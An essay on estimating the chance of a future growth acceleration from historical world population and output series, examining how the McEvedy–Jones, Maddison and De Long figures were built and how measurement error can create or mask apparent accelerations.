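# Estimating the chance of a future growth acceleration from historical growth episodes, and what measurement error does to the estimate

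## The question and the terms it needs

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Rough estimates of it go back to before farming began, and they suggest that the world economy took thousands of years for each of its early doublings and now doubles in about two decades. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, starts his series at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and ends it at $74 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. That is between fifteen and sixteen doublings in twelve thousand years, the last of which took nineteen years. Some forecasters take this record as a reason to expect growth to speed up sharply again. The strength of that reason depends on the quality of the early figures and on what kind of change they record.

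In his blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano makes the case for acceleration by listing how long each doubling of world output took. Using estimates by the economist Brad De Long, he counts 1,000 years for the first doubling after the start of the Common Era, about 600 for the next, then 200, 100 and 40. The rest of the list runs 40, 20, 15, 20 and "more than 20", which weakens the argument because the doublings stopped getting shorter in the 1970s. Christiano still thinks acceleration will probably resume at some point. A commenter on the post draws the opposite conclusion, because world output has doubled three times since 1965 while annual growth fell from about 6% to about 3.5%. The commenter knows of no earlier run of three doublings that left growth slower than before.

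Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, faces a similar conflict. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years with no sign of speeding up, but growth in total world output has accelerated over 10,000 years. For the near future he leans towards the recent trend, which has better data, and he gives the long-run trend more weight the further ahead he looks.

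### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate here is the proportional change in total output per year, unless the words "per person" are added. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which published both Roodman and Davidson, explains gross world product (GWP) as the number of people times their average income. Total output can therefore double because the population doubles while average income stays the same, which is roughly how output grew for most of history.

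The doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double. For steady growth it is 0.693 divided by the growth rate. This formula underestimates the doubling time at very high rates if growth compounds once a year, so the table gives exact figures.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 25 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 1,390 years | 1.01 |
| 0.5% | 139 years | 1.13 |
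| 3% | 23 years | 2.1 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 |
| 100% | 1 year | 34 million |

The world economy of the past century sits close to the 3% row.

Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate, so every doubling takes equally long. In superexponential growth the rate itself rises as the quantity grows, and doublings get shorter. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), covers both cases with an equation that comes down to this:

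growth rate = s × size^B

Here s is a constant and B is the scale exponent, which measures how strongly growth responds to size. Growth is exponential if B is 0, because size then makes no difference, and superexponential if B is above 0. The economist Michael Kremer argued for a B of 1 for world population in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). With B at 1, a doubling that takes 100 years is followed by doublings that take 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and the infinite series adds up to 200 years. Such a curve therefore reaches infinity at a definite date, which no real economy can do. Roodman's estimate for output since 10,000 BCE is about 0.55, which means each doubling takes roughly two-thirds as long as the one before.

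Growth can also rise without following any such law. In a step change, an economy moves from one roughly constant growth rate to a higher one and stays there. The agricultural and industrial revolutions are usually proposed as examples.

### Three histories that look the same at first

Suppose an economy of size 100 has long grown by 0.1% a year, then grows by 1% a year for fifty years and reaches 164. Growth might then return to 0.1% while the economy keeps its gains, which would be a one-off rise in level. Output might instead fall back to its old trend. Or growth might continue at 1%, which would be a lasting rise in the growth rate. Two hundred years later, the economy's size would be 201 in the first case, 128 in the second and 1,203 in the third. The output figures up to year fifty are identical in all three cases, so nobody could tell from them alone which would follow.

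A forecaster who counts past accelerations wants only those that last, and recognising one takes a long run of later data. Recoveries make this harder. In Kremer's table, world population falls from 360 million in 1300 to 350 million in 1400, the century of the Black Death, and then grows by 0.19% a year until 1500. That is slightly faster than any earlier rate in the table, but some of that growth made up for the earlier losses.

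A temporary boom can also turn into lasting growth. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), his essay on pre-modern growth, the researcher Ben Garfinkel summarises the historian Robert Allen's account of England. Expanding trade set off a boom, especially in textiles, and pushed wages unusually high. High wages and cheap coal then made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines, and invention sustained growth for longer than trade alone could have. If Allen is right, the most important acceleration on record began as the kind of boom that normally fades.

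### Why population stands in for output

Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so world output mostly rose and fell with population. The standard explanation goes back to Thomas Malthus. In Kremer's version, land is fixed, and output depends on technology and the number of people working the land. Each extra person adds less output than the last, so income per person falls as population rises. Population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below.

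If technology improves by 10%, everyone is at first 10% richer. Population then grows, and crowding lowers income per person until it is back where it began and population growth stops. If land's share of output is one-third, which Kremer considers a generous figure, population and output both end up 33% larger (1.1 cubed is 1.33). A single invention therefore raises the level of output only once. Output keeps growing only if inventions keep arriving, and it grows faster only if they arrive faster.

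Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested the prediction across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They reasoned that regions that took up farming early had better technology later, and should therefore have had denser populations without being richer. Because dense population might itself have produced the technology, they used the number of domesticable plant and animal species native to each region to isolate differences in the start of farming that population could not have caused. Better technology and more productive land were associated with denser population, but their estimated effects on income per person were about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The population result is more reliable than the income result, because income estimates for those centuries often assume from the start that people lived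 near subsistence.

Most of the early output figures were also calculated from that assumption. Roodman's $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people times $400 a year, the economist Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. If the true population was 6 million, the same method would give $2.4 billion. A level error is a gap between the estimated and the true figure at some date, and a level error in population produces the same percentage error in output. As long as the calculation holds income per person fixed, the growth rate of output equals the growth rate of population.

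De Long says in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (1998, reprinted by Equitable Growth in 2014) that he combines population totals from Kremer with "largely-Malthusian" estimates of income. Kremer took many of his totals from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Maddison drew heavily on the same atlas for everything before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Acceleration in an early output series therefore doesn't independently confirm acceleration in a population series. Roodman concedes that calling such output "observed" stretches the truth.

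Population tracks output only while people stay poor. Ashraf and Galor estimate that income per person has risen about tenfold in the past two centuries, so population is a bad guide to output for that period.

### How fast counts as rapid

Davidson calls growth "explosive" when GWP rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. In Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so 30% would be the next tenfold step, which gives the threshold some historical basis. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) still uses it, in a scenario where world growth reaches 15% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. The scenario follows the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also thought output could double several times a year.

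A stricter standard is output doubling within a year, or 100% annual growth. In Christiano's illustration of a resumed acceleration, output grows that fast after doublings that take 20, 10, 5 and 2 years.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) tightens the 30% definition by requiring world output in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes a quick rebound from a crash, but a short boom would still qualify. One of the paper's arguments for explosive growth describes a surge in output that might be temporary, and a single year of that surge would meet the definition.

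Both thresholds are much higher than what people usually mean by an acceleration. Historians would treat a lasting rise in world growth from 3% to 6% as a major event, but it would not count as explosive under either definition. The chance of some further acceleration is therefore different from the chance of 30% growth, and must be at least as large.

### From the record to a forecast

Arguments from past growth to future growth usually contain three claims: that growth accelerated, that accelerations recur at some rate, and that the rate still applies. People tend to treat these as a single claim, but each needs its own evidence, and someone can accept the first and reject the others.

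It is hard to dispute that growth accelerated. Kremer admits that his data contain errors but still sees "little doubt" that population growth has risen over human history. Garfinkel, who thinks most pre-modern figures are extremely unreliable, agrees that economic growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he denies that this rise continued a much older trend, and he thinks a single transition fits the evidence at least as well.

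Recurrence is harder to show. It requires a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster counts, and a base rate, the frequency with which the event occurs in that class. If Garfinkel's single transition is the only case, there is hardly any base rate to estimate. Christiano replies in the comments that accelerations seem to arrive more or less at random, on a timescale set by how fast the economy is already growing, so a forecaster should allow a significant chance of one in each doubling of output. Counting by doublings instead of years gives recent history much more weight. Christiano's list has five doublings in the nineteen centuries up to 1900 and four since, so the period since 1900 is a small part of the record in years but nearly half of it in doublings.

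Even a well-measured rate might not apply to the future. Davidson explains the long acceleration by a loop in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer societies began to have fewer children. A rate taken from the centuries before then would therefore apply today only if something restored the loop, and Davidson suggests that AI able to do people's work could do so. He also argues, without relying on any theory, that another rise can't be ruled out, because growth has risen greatly before, nobody is sure why, and 120 years of steady growth is too short a record. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear how much weight predictions should give to the long record.

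Forecasters who don't look at the long record give very different answers. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year up to 2100. The survey gave them growth rates only for 1900 to 2000, so their confidence is weak evidence about what the older history implies. Roodman, who knows that history well, also has doubts about the third claim. His fitted curve goes to infinity around 2047, but in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay he wrote that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and that he would put "significant weight" on those episodes being entirely in the past.

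## How the long-run population and output series were made

Very little of the early record comes from counting people. Ancient China and Rome took censuses, as Open Philanthropy notes in its plain-language account of Roodman's work. But according to *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), a post on the history blog Book and Sword, serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, even though they start from the surviving census figures. Estimates for the Americas in 1492 rely on archaeological remains and the reports of early travellers and colonists, and differ by a factor of twenty. A world total for the year 1 combines regions like these, most of which have worse evidence than Rome.

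### Who copied whom

Kremer's population series, which De Long reused, combines two older sources. For dates before 10,000 BCE, Kremer used a 1960 *Scientific American* article by the ecologist Edward Deevey. Deevey put the human population at 125,000 in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. The figure for 300,000 BCE is an assumed density of 0.012 people per square kilometre multiplied by an assumed inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres.

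The economist Robin Hanson called Deevey's figures "forty year old speculations" and preferred two newer estimates, but Roodman found problems with both. One came from genetic evidence of a population bottleneck two million years ago, which shows how many people left descendants but is a poor guide to how many were alive. The other was Kenneth Weiss's calculation of 0.5 million people, although the density and area in his paper multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss quickly assumed the paper contained an error. Roodman went back to Deevey's figures because nobody had obviously improved on them.

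Kremer relied on McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) for population figures from 10,000 BCE to 1900. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel concluded that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier, presumably this atlas. In De Long's copy of the series, population grows from 4 million to 123 million in that period. That is almost five doublings, about a third as many as world output has had since 10,000 BCE.

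McEvedy and Jones based their population estimates for still earlier times partly on the density of present-day gorillas, according to Toby Newberry's survey of population datasets for What We Owe the Future.

Several later series mostly repeat the atlas, so they provide little independent check on it. The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE) maps population and land use over the past 12,000 years. Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues (2017) describe version 3.2 in *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene*. For pre-modern population they cite McEvedy and Jones, Maddison, and the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci, and Roodman sees no sign that they added new information. Newberry found HYDE essentially identical to the atlas, apart from United Nations figures since the mid-twentieth century and some regional estimates that he could not trace. He still recommends HYDE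 as the best dataset from 5000 BCE onwards, but warns that the quality of all the long-run estimates is "surprisingly poor".

Livi-Bacci took his early figures from the French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben, who produced the main alternative to the atlas. Biraben said he had neither the time nor the means to look for new evidence. He collected published figures for each country, then "drew a curve through these figures and extended it into the past". John Durand, who reviewed earlier estimates, graded those of the economist Colin Clark from A to D. Most got a D, which meant that Clark had no data for that place and time and had assumed a growth rate. A growth rate calculated from such a figure is therefore the one Clark assumed.

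The population figures for the period after 1650 have a separate origin. In *Historical Population Estimates*, Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002) trace the consensus on them to Walter Willcox. Alexander Carr-Saunders and Durand supported and modified his work, and the United Nations endorsed it. Willcox particularly wanted to show that population grew in the seventeenth century, because he saw that growth as evidence of the worldwide impact of European expansion.

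De Long remarked in 1998 that it hardly mattered whose population estimates he used, since nearly all of them were close together. He added that this agreement did not make them correct.

### How McEvedy and Jones filled the gaps

The most detailed criticism of the atlas comes from Timothy Guinnane, an economic historian at Yale. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), a working paper that the *Journal of Economic History* published in revised form in 2023, he argues that most of the atlas's country figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones were open about this, joking that they hadn't pulled their figures out of the sky, or "not often". For Burma, they cite one count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, but their graph starts in 400 BCE.

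The compilers worked backwards from a modern census where they had one. Elsewhere they often borrowed growth rates from places they thought similar. In their figures, Afghanistan has exactly half the population of Iran in every year before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. In 35% of the countries with figures for both dates, population exactly doubles between the years 1 and 1000.

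McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for the year 1 by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted. Caldwell and Schindlmayr called this dangerously circular. A forecaster who fits a growth curve to the series will partly recover the curve that McEvedy and Jones had in mind when they chose the numbers.

Using population as a stand-in for output introduces another circularity. McEvedy and Jones estimated the population of medieval Poland and many other places by asking how many people that kind of economy could have supported. Maddison then preferred their African figures to older ones because they had assumed "a more dynamic growth process". Elsewhere he revised their atlas, changing 23% of its country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500 by Guinnane's count, including a doubling of the estimate for Peru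 in 1000. Maddison's population series is therefore partly independent of the atlas for 1500, and less so for earlier dates.

England offers a rare test of the atlas, because E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield reconstructed its population back to 1541, starting from the 1841 census and using estimates of births, deaths and migration. Their figures imply that the population of England and Wales grew by 0.5% a year from 1600 to 1650, shrank by 0.07% a year from 1650 to 1700, and grew by 0.26% a year from 1700 to 1750. The atlas shows growth of 0.32%, 0.26% and 0.10% for the same periods, so it misses the stagnation after 1650 even though England is one of the best-documented countries in the world.

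Some of Guinnane's objections matter more for comparisons between countries than for world totals. McEvedy and Jones rounded every figure above 100 million to the nearest 5 million, which changes a world total of 170 million by at most 1.5%. Economists have split the atlas's regions into modern countries, which gives every country in a region the same growth rate by construction. The cross-country test by Ashraf and Galor described earlier relied on such countries. When Guinnane dropped them, the main result stayed statistically significant but its size changed greatly. He also re-ran a study by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, who credit the potato with raising population in Europe, Asia and Africa after 1750. Their main result lost statistical significance when he removed the African countries made by splitting regions, but stayed significant when he removed such countries everywhere.

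The borrowed growth rates also make world totals less reliable. McEvedy and Jones gave many countries the same growth rate and therefore the same error, which remains when the countries are added up. If they had guessed each country separately, some guesses would have been too high and others too low, and the errors would have partly cancelled.

Economists who used the atlas had already defended it. Ashraf and Galor called it "unparalleled" in providing comparable estimates across countries and noted that the field treats it as a standard source. Nunn and Qian argued that random errors in the quantity being explained do not bias a study's results, and that their method removes any error that is constant for a country or common to all countries in a given year. Guinnane accepts the mathematics but denies that the atlas's errors are of these kinds. Its rounding errors, for example, grow with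 population size. A stronger defence, which also applies to world series, is that no other source has the same coverage. That justifies using the atlas with wide margins of error, but it is no reason to think the figures are accurate.

### How wide the margins are

Roodman observes that published world totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but the U.S. Census Bureau's table of eight sets of estimates shows much wider gaps at the dates that matter most for early growth. HYDE also gives margins of error for selected dates, with linear interpolation between them. The HYDE margins for 1000 and 1500 in the table below are interpolated.

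| Date | Published world population, millions | Highest above lowest | HYDE's stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1 to 10 | 900% | ±100% |
| 1 CE | 170 to 400 | 135% | ±75% |
| 1000 | 254 to 345 | 36% | about ±46% |
| 1500 | 425 to 540 | 27% | about ±31% |
| 1700 | 600 to 679 | 13% | ±25% |
| 1900 | 1,550 to 1,762 | 14% | ±5% |
| 2000 | none given | none given | ±1% |

The lowest published estimate of world population in the year 1 is the atlas's 170 million. Kremer's series, which most forecasters use, has the same figure. Biraben has 255 million, Durand has 270 to 330 million, and the United Nations gave a range of 200 to 400 million in 1973.

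The estimates for 1700 differ by only 13%, but HYDE's builders, who drew on several of them, allow for an error of 25% in either direction. Estimates can also be close because there are few of them. The gap is 7% for 1400, for which only Biraben and the atlas give a figure, and 53% for 1750, for which there are seven sources. The Census Bureau's table also omits some estimates. De Long mentions one by Blaxter, for around 5000 BCE, that is about eight times as high as those of other authorities.

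HYDE's margins are also rough judgements, and Klein Goldewijk and colleagues do not say how likely the true figure is to lie inside them. Roodman still used them to give older figures less weight in his curve fitting, so that a figure for 10,000 BCE counts a third as much as a recent one and a figure for the year 1 counts a little under half as much. His rough justification for the weights assumes that errors at successive dates are independent, which is doubtful for figures that one pair of authors chose to fit a smooth curve.

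### How De Long turned population growth into income

Estimating world output also requires figures for income per person, for which the early evidence is even thinner. De Long began with Maddison's estimates of world income from 1820 on and compared them with world population growth. The two moved closely together until about the Second World War. Each additional percentage point of annual population growth was associated with $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars.

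De Long read this as Malthus's link between income and population growth, and ran it in reverse. If higher income produces faster population growth, the speed of population growth in an earlier century should reveal what income was. His table has an income of $340 in 1 million BCE, when population hardly grew at all, so the calculation comes to this:

income per person = $340 + $1,165 × population growth in % per year

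Roodman worked out from De Long's numbers that the growth rate for each date before 1800 is an average over three neighbouring intervals. For the year 1, the intervals are 200 BCE to 1 CE, 1 to 14 CE, and 14 to 200 CE. In Kremer's series, population grew by 0.063%, 0.045% and 0.057% a year in those intervals, which averages 0.055%. Multiplying 0.055 by $1,165 gives $64, and adding $340 gives $404, the figure in De Long's table. For the year 1000, the average is 0.132%, which adds $154 to the $340 and gives $494.

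De Long's income figures for the years 1 and 1000 therefore contain no evidence about what people earned or ate. Income rises by $90 between those dates only because Kremer's population grows faster around the year 1000. An error in population then affects the output series twice, through the number of people and through their estimated income. If the population in 1200 was 400 million, as Biraben thought, instead of Kremer's 360 million, the same formula raises income in the year 1000 from $494 to $535.

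Roodman's main objection to the method is that De Long measured the relationship using data from the period when the world was escaping the Malthusian pattern, then applied it to the millennia when that pattern held. He also objects that the data include filled-in values for 1800, 1850, 1875 and other years, and that De Long matched income in 1800 with population growth over the next fifty years, but income in 1960 with growth over the next five.

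De Long's preferred series also adjusts for the value of new kinds of goods. Ordinary output statistics largely miss this value, a criticism he took from the economist William Nordhaus. De Long estimated that three-quarters of present-day spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, and "somewhat arbitrarily" added a further fourfold rise in income since then. World output in 2000 is about 2,200 times its level in the year 1 with the adjustment, and about 560 times without it, in the version he calls "ex-Nordhaus". Roodman leaves the adjustment out because new and better goods also appeared before 1800, and nobody has measured those gains.

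### Roodman's alternative, and where the two disagree

Roodman kept Maddison's income figures for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and used the $400 subsistence figure for 10,000 BCE and earlier. For the dates between, he assumed that income had completed the same share of its proportional growth as population had. Suppose income goes from $400 to $467 while population goes from 4 million to 170 million. When population reaches 50 million, it has completed about 67% of its proportional growth, so income has too, and stands at about $444.

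This rule interpolates between known points, and Maddison's figures alone determine whether the line rises or falls. It assigns higher income to larger populations between 1000 and 1500, when his income estimates rise, and lower income to larger populations between 1 and 1000, when they fall.

De Long's method has income moving the other way in that first millennium:

| Year | Maddison | De Long, ex-Nordhaus |
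|---|---|---|
| 1 | $467 | $404 |
| 1000 | $453 | $494 |
| 1500 | $566 | $512 |

Income per person falls by 3% over the millennium in Maddison's series, too little to distinguish from no change with evidence of this quality, while it rises by 22% in De Long's. With Kremer's population figures, world output grows by 51% using Maddison's incomes and by 91% using De Long's.

The two methods also disagree about the Black Death. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the plague. Roodman's rule has world income falling from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell, a problem he acknowledges. De Long's formula has income rising from $331 to $476, which is the expected direction. That rise results from fast population growth after 1400, though, and its size depends on how he averaged the growth rates.

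Roodman builds on Maddison's series and uses De Long's only to test whether his results change. Newberry considers De Long's ex-Nordhaus series the most accurate available, partly because the Maddison Project database, which continues Maddison's work, starts only in the year 1 and has no clear way to add its regions up to a world total.

### Interpolated points and newer releases

Many of the figures in these series are interpolations, calculated from the figures on either side. De Long's table has a world population of 190 million in the year 400, 195 million in 500 and 200 million in 600. The figure for 500 is exactly halfway between the other two, while the atlas has 190 million for that year. His figures for 700 and 900 are also exactly or almost exactly halfway between their neighbours.

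An interpolated figure adds no information because it is calculated entirely from its neighbours. A statistical program will still treat 400 to 500 and 500 to 600 as two separate observations of growth at about 0.025% a year, when there is only one observation covering two centuries. Adding more such points makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Interpolation also erases whatever happened between the known dates, so an epidemic and a recovery would appear as steady growth.

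HYDE contains many evenly spaced figures of this kind. The dataset's description, *Anthropogenic land-use estimates for the Holocene; HYDE 3.2*, lists steps of 1,000 years up to the year 1, then 100 years up to 1700 and 10 years up to 2000. Reasonable interpolation is useful to climate modellers, who need regular figures for every region. Roodman left HYDE's population figures out of his analysis because they would add spurious information to a study of growth. His output series has a similar weakness, since its incomes between 10,000 BCE and 1500 are based on only four dates.

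Newer releases have changed the early record less than their dates might suggest. HYDE 3.3 has replaced version 3.2, with updated population estimates and a finer division of land use, according to Baselight's *History Database Of The Global Environment*. Our World in Data last updated its long-run world output series on 29 July 2026, but the historical part still comes from the 2023 edition of the Maddison Project Database and Maddison's own 2010 figures.

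When Equitable Growth reprinted De Long's estimates in 2014, he wrote that his thinking had changed and that it was time to update them, but the reprint kept the 1998 text. AI Impacts uses the ex-Nordhaus version of the estimates for its page on historical growth. It calls them plausible but says it has not analysed them in depth.

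## How data errors create and hide accelerations

A growth rate is calculated from two estimates of size, so an error in one estimate distorts the growth rates for both the period before it and the period after it. If the population figure for the year 1 is too low, growth looks too slow before that year and too fast after it, and steady growth looks like an acceleration. A figure that is too high has the opposite effect and can hide a real acceleration.

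### The error formula

Let e, the log level error, be the natural logarithm of estimated size divided by true size. It is 0 for a perfect estimate, 0.22 for one that is 25% too high and −0.22 for one that is 20% too low. Average growth over a period is the change in the logarithm of size divided by the number of years, so:

measured growth = true growth + (e at the end − e at the start) ÷ years in between

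If the estimates at the start and end of a period are wrong by the same percentage, the error cancels out of the growth rate. If every figure in McEvedy and Jones's atlas were 30% too low, the atlas would still give the right growth rates. A change in the percentage error distorts the growth rate, but less so over longer periods. If only the later estimate is 25% too high, it adds 0.22 percentage points a year to estimated growth over a century, but only 0.022 over a millennium.

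Even modern population figures can distort growth estimates over short periods. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel recalls that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's then-current population differed by up to 15%. China had about a fifth of the world's people, so the gap came to about 3% of the world total. An error of that size changes measured world population growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over a decade, but by only about 0.015 points a year over two centuries.

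If only the middle of three estimates is wrong, the error raises the growth rate in one period and lowers it in the other, with the larger distortion in the shorter period.

### The year 1

Kremer's series puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, and the U.S. Census Bureau lists the same three figures for McEvedy and Jones. By these figures, population grew 42.5-fold in the first 10,000 years (0.037% a year) and 2.5-fold in the next 1,500 (0.061% a year), so the growth rate seems to have risen by more than 60%.

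If population had grown at a constant rate from Kremer's 4 million to his 425 million, the rate would have been 0.041% a year and population would have reached 231 million in the year 1. An estimate of 231 million for that year, 36% above Kremer's, therefore removes the acceleration, and any higher estimate turns it into a slowdown. Biraben's estimate is 255 million, 1.5 times Kremer's. Combined with Kremer's 4 million and 425 million, it gives growth of 0.042% a year before the year 1 and 0.034% after it.

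Maddison's figure is almost exactly the one that makes the two rates equal. According to *The World Economy*, an OECD website presenting his work, world population rose 22-fold over the past millennium and by a sixth in the millennium before. Working back from the 5,921 million people in Roodman's table for 1998 gives about 269 million for the year 1000 and 231 million for the year 1. Roodman notes that for Asia in the year 1, Maddison tended to replace the atlas's estimates with higher ones from other sources. That choice is enough to determine whether the estimates show world growth accelerating.

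The next table shows average growth per year in four series. Every row starts from 4 million people in 10,000 BCE.

| Source | 10,000 BCE to 1 | 1 to 1000 | 1000 to 1500 | 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 0.037% | 0.044% | 0.094% | 0.061% |
| Maddison | 0.041% | 0.015% | 0.097% | 0.043% |
| Biraben | 0.042% | 0.000% | 0.119% | 0.039% |
| United Nations, 1999 | 0.043% | 0.003% | 0.096% | 0.034% |

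In the last three series, growth slows sharply after the year 1 and speeds up after 1000. The growth rates in the first column differ much less between sources. Their population figures for the year 1 run from 170 to 300 million, but that difference is spread over 10,000 years. The first column also depends on the starting population. With 1 million people in 10,000 BCE, the lowest published estimate, growth up to the year 1 rises to 0.051%, and more than half of the acceleration in Kremer's series disappears.

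In his exchange with Garfinkel, Christiano ran the later growth rate backwards as a check. He supposed that world output grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, which is about what Roodman's figures show. At the same rate, output would have grown by a factor of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000, over the previous 10,000 years. Output in the year 1, divided by 13,000, would have fed about 15,000 people worldwide at Maddison's subsistence income. If the fivefold figure is right, growth must have been slower before the year 1 than after it.

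But the fivefold figure depends on the estimate for the year 1. Christiano added that if that estimate was too low and the world only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth over the earlier 10,000 years, which he found far more plausible. The population would then have been 212 million in the year 1 and about 2 million in 10,000 BCE, which is within the published range of 1 to 10 million.

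Moving the end date from 1500 to 1700 makes the acceleration harder to remove by revising the figures for the year 1. Steady population growth from 10,000 BCE to the atlas's 610 million in 1700 would have reached 294 million in the year 1, still slightly below the United Nations' 300 million. Steady output growth over the same period would require output in the year 1 to be 2.3 times Roodman's figure. Christiano thought an error of a factor of two or more was "super plausible" for that date, and provisionally accepted that an error that large rules out any conclusion about growth rates before or after it.

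### The noise floor

Errors at other dates have the same effect, and their typical size limits how small a change in growth anyone could detect. If the errors in the log level at two dates are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the spurious growth rate between the dates has a standard deviation of √2 × σ ÷ the number of years between them. If σ is 25% and the dates are 200 years apart, that is 0.18% a year, or three to four times the growth rates of about 0.04% to 0.06% in the example above. A measured rate of 0.2% for such a period would be weak evidence that population grew at all.

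An error of 25% is not a pessimistic assumption for estimates of ancient dates' populations. What We Owe the Future uses the phrase "educated guess-work" to describe the method behind all six population datasets it considered.

Comparing growth over two successive 200-year periods is noisier than measuring growth over one, because the error at the middle date counts twice. The spurious difference between the two growth rates has a standard deviation of √6 × σ ÷ 200, or 0.31% a year. If the true growth rate is 0.05% a year, the two dates used to measure it have to be about 1,400 years apart to reduce the noise to half that rate. Most century-by-century growth rates from these series are therefore useless on their own.

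Errors at neighbouring dates are probably not independent, however. Someone who overestimates how densely people lived in the Roman Empire in one century will probably overestimate it in the next, and the shared part of the error cancels. If the correlation between the two errors is ρ, the formula becomes σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ)) ÷ years. With 25% errors it gives these standard deviations for spurious annual growth:

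| Correlation between errors | 100 years apart | 200 years apart | 1,000 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35% | 0.18% | 0.035% |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 0.13% | 0.025% |
| 0.9 | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.011% |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, the noise over 200 years is as large as the growth rate itself, and the correlation probably weakens over longer periods. Biraben's estimate of world population is 50% above McEvedy and Jones's in the year 1, 35% above it in 200 and 8% above it in 400, but 4% below it in 1000. The error in at least one series must therefore change greatly over the millennium. The gap changes by an average of 0.045% a year, which is as much as the average annual growth in McEvedy and Jones's atlas over the same period.

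Independent errors would also tend to make fast and slow periods alternate, because each error pushes the growth rates before and after it in opposite directions. The atlas's figures show little of this alternation, but they could still be wrong at every date, because McEvedy and Jones were fitting their numbers to a smooth curve.

Strongly correlated errors can still bias estimates of growth if they shrink over time. HYDE's margin of error falls from 75% in the year 1 to 25% in 1700. If the true population was higher than the atlas's figures by those percentages, it grew 0.055% a year between the two dates, instead of the 0.075% the atlas implies. Roodman tested his fitted curve against errors that shrink this way.

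An accurate figure can cause the same problem if it comes from an unusual year. Kremer's series shows growth of 0.19% a year after the Black Death, but the rate falls to 0.08% if a forecaster skips the figure for 1400 and averages growth over the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. The formula still applies, but e now stands for a temporary departure from the trend.

Output series also contain errors in income per person. Switching from Maddison's income estimates to De Long's adds 0.024 percentage points to annual output growth from the year 1 to 1000, as much as the acceleration across the year 1 in Kremer's population figures.

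### How error can hide an acceleration in a regression

Random errors don't average out in the kind of regression that Kremer used, even though it fits a curve to all the dates at once. The regression explains the growth rate in each period by population at its start, so the starting figure enters the calculation twice, as the size that is supposed to explain growth and as the base from which growth is measured.

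Suppose the world's population is constant at 200 million, but a compiler estimates it at 200 million for one century, 250 million for the next and 200 million for the one after. Measured growth is then 0.22% a year from the smaller starting figure and −0.22% a year from the larger one. A regression on these figures would show larger populations growing more slowly, even though size has no effect on growth in this example. Such errors pull the estimate of the scale exponent B downwards and can make a real acceleration look like steady growth.

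Statisticians call this errors-in-variables bias. The algebra is simplest if growth rises by b for each unit of log size, so that b plays the role of B. With V as the variance of true log size across the starting dates, and all periods of equal length, the regression gives approximately:

estimated b = (b × V − (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ years) ÷ (V + σ²)

The σ² in the denominator shrinks the estimate towards zero, because errors spread out the measured sizes without changing true growth. The subtracted term appears because the calculation uses the starting figure twice, and it can make the estimate negative.

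For dates from 10,000 BCE to 1600 in Roodman's table, V is about 2.2. If growth really rose by 0.02 percentage points a year for each unit of log size, roughly the slope in those figures, independent errors of 25% and periods of 200 years would lower the estimate by about 70%. If successive errors had a correlation of 0.9, they would lower it by about 10%. Regressions limited to a few early centuries do worse because population varied so little. In the atlas, population rises by only 56% from the year 1 to 1000, so errors of 25% would be larger than most of the differences in size in the regression.

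Real fluctuations in modern data have a similar effect. A boom year raises the level of output and lowers the growth that follows. Roodman suspected that this biased his estimate of B downwards, and found that the estimate rose from 0.43 to 0.55 when he used ten-yearly instead of annual figures after 1950.

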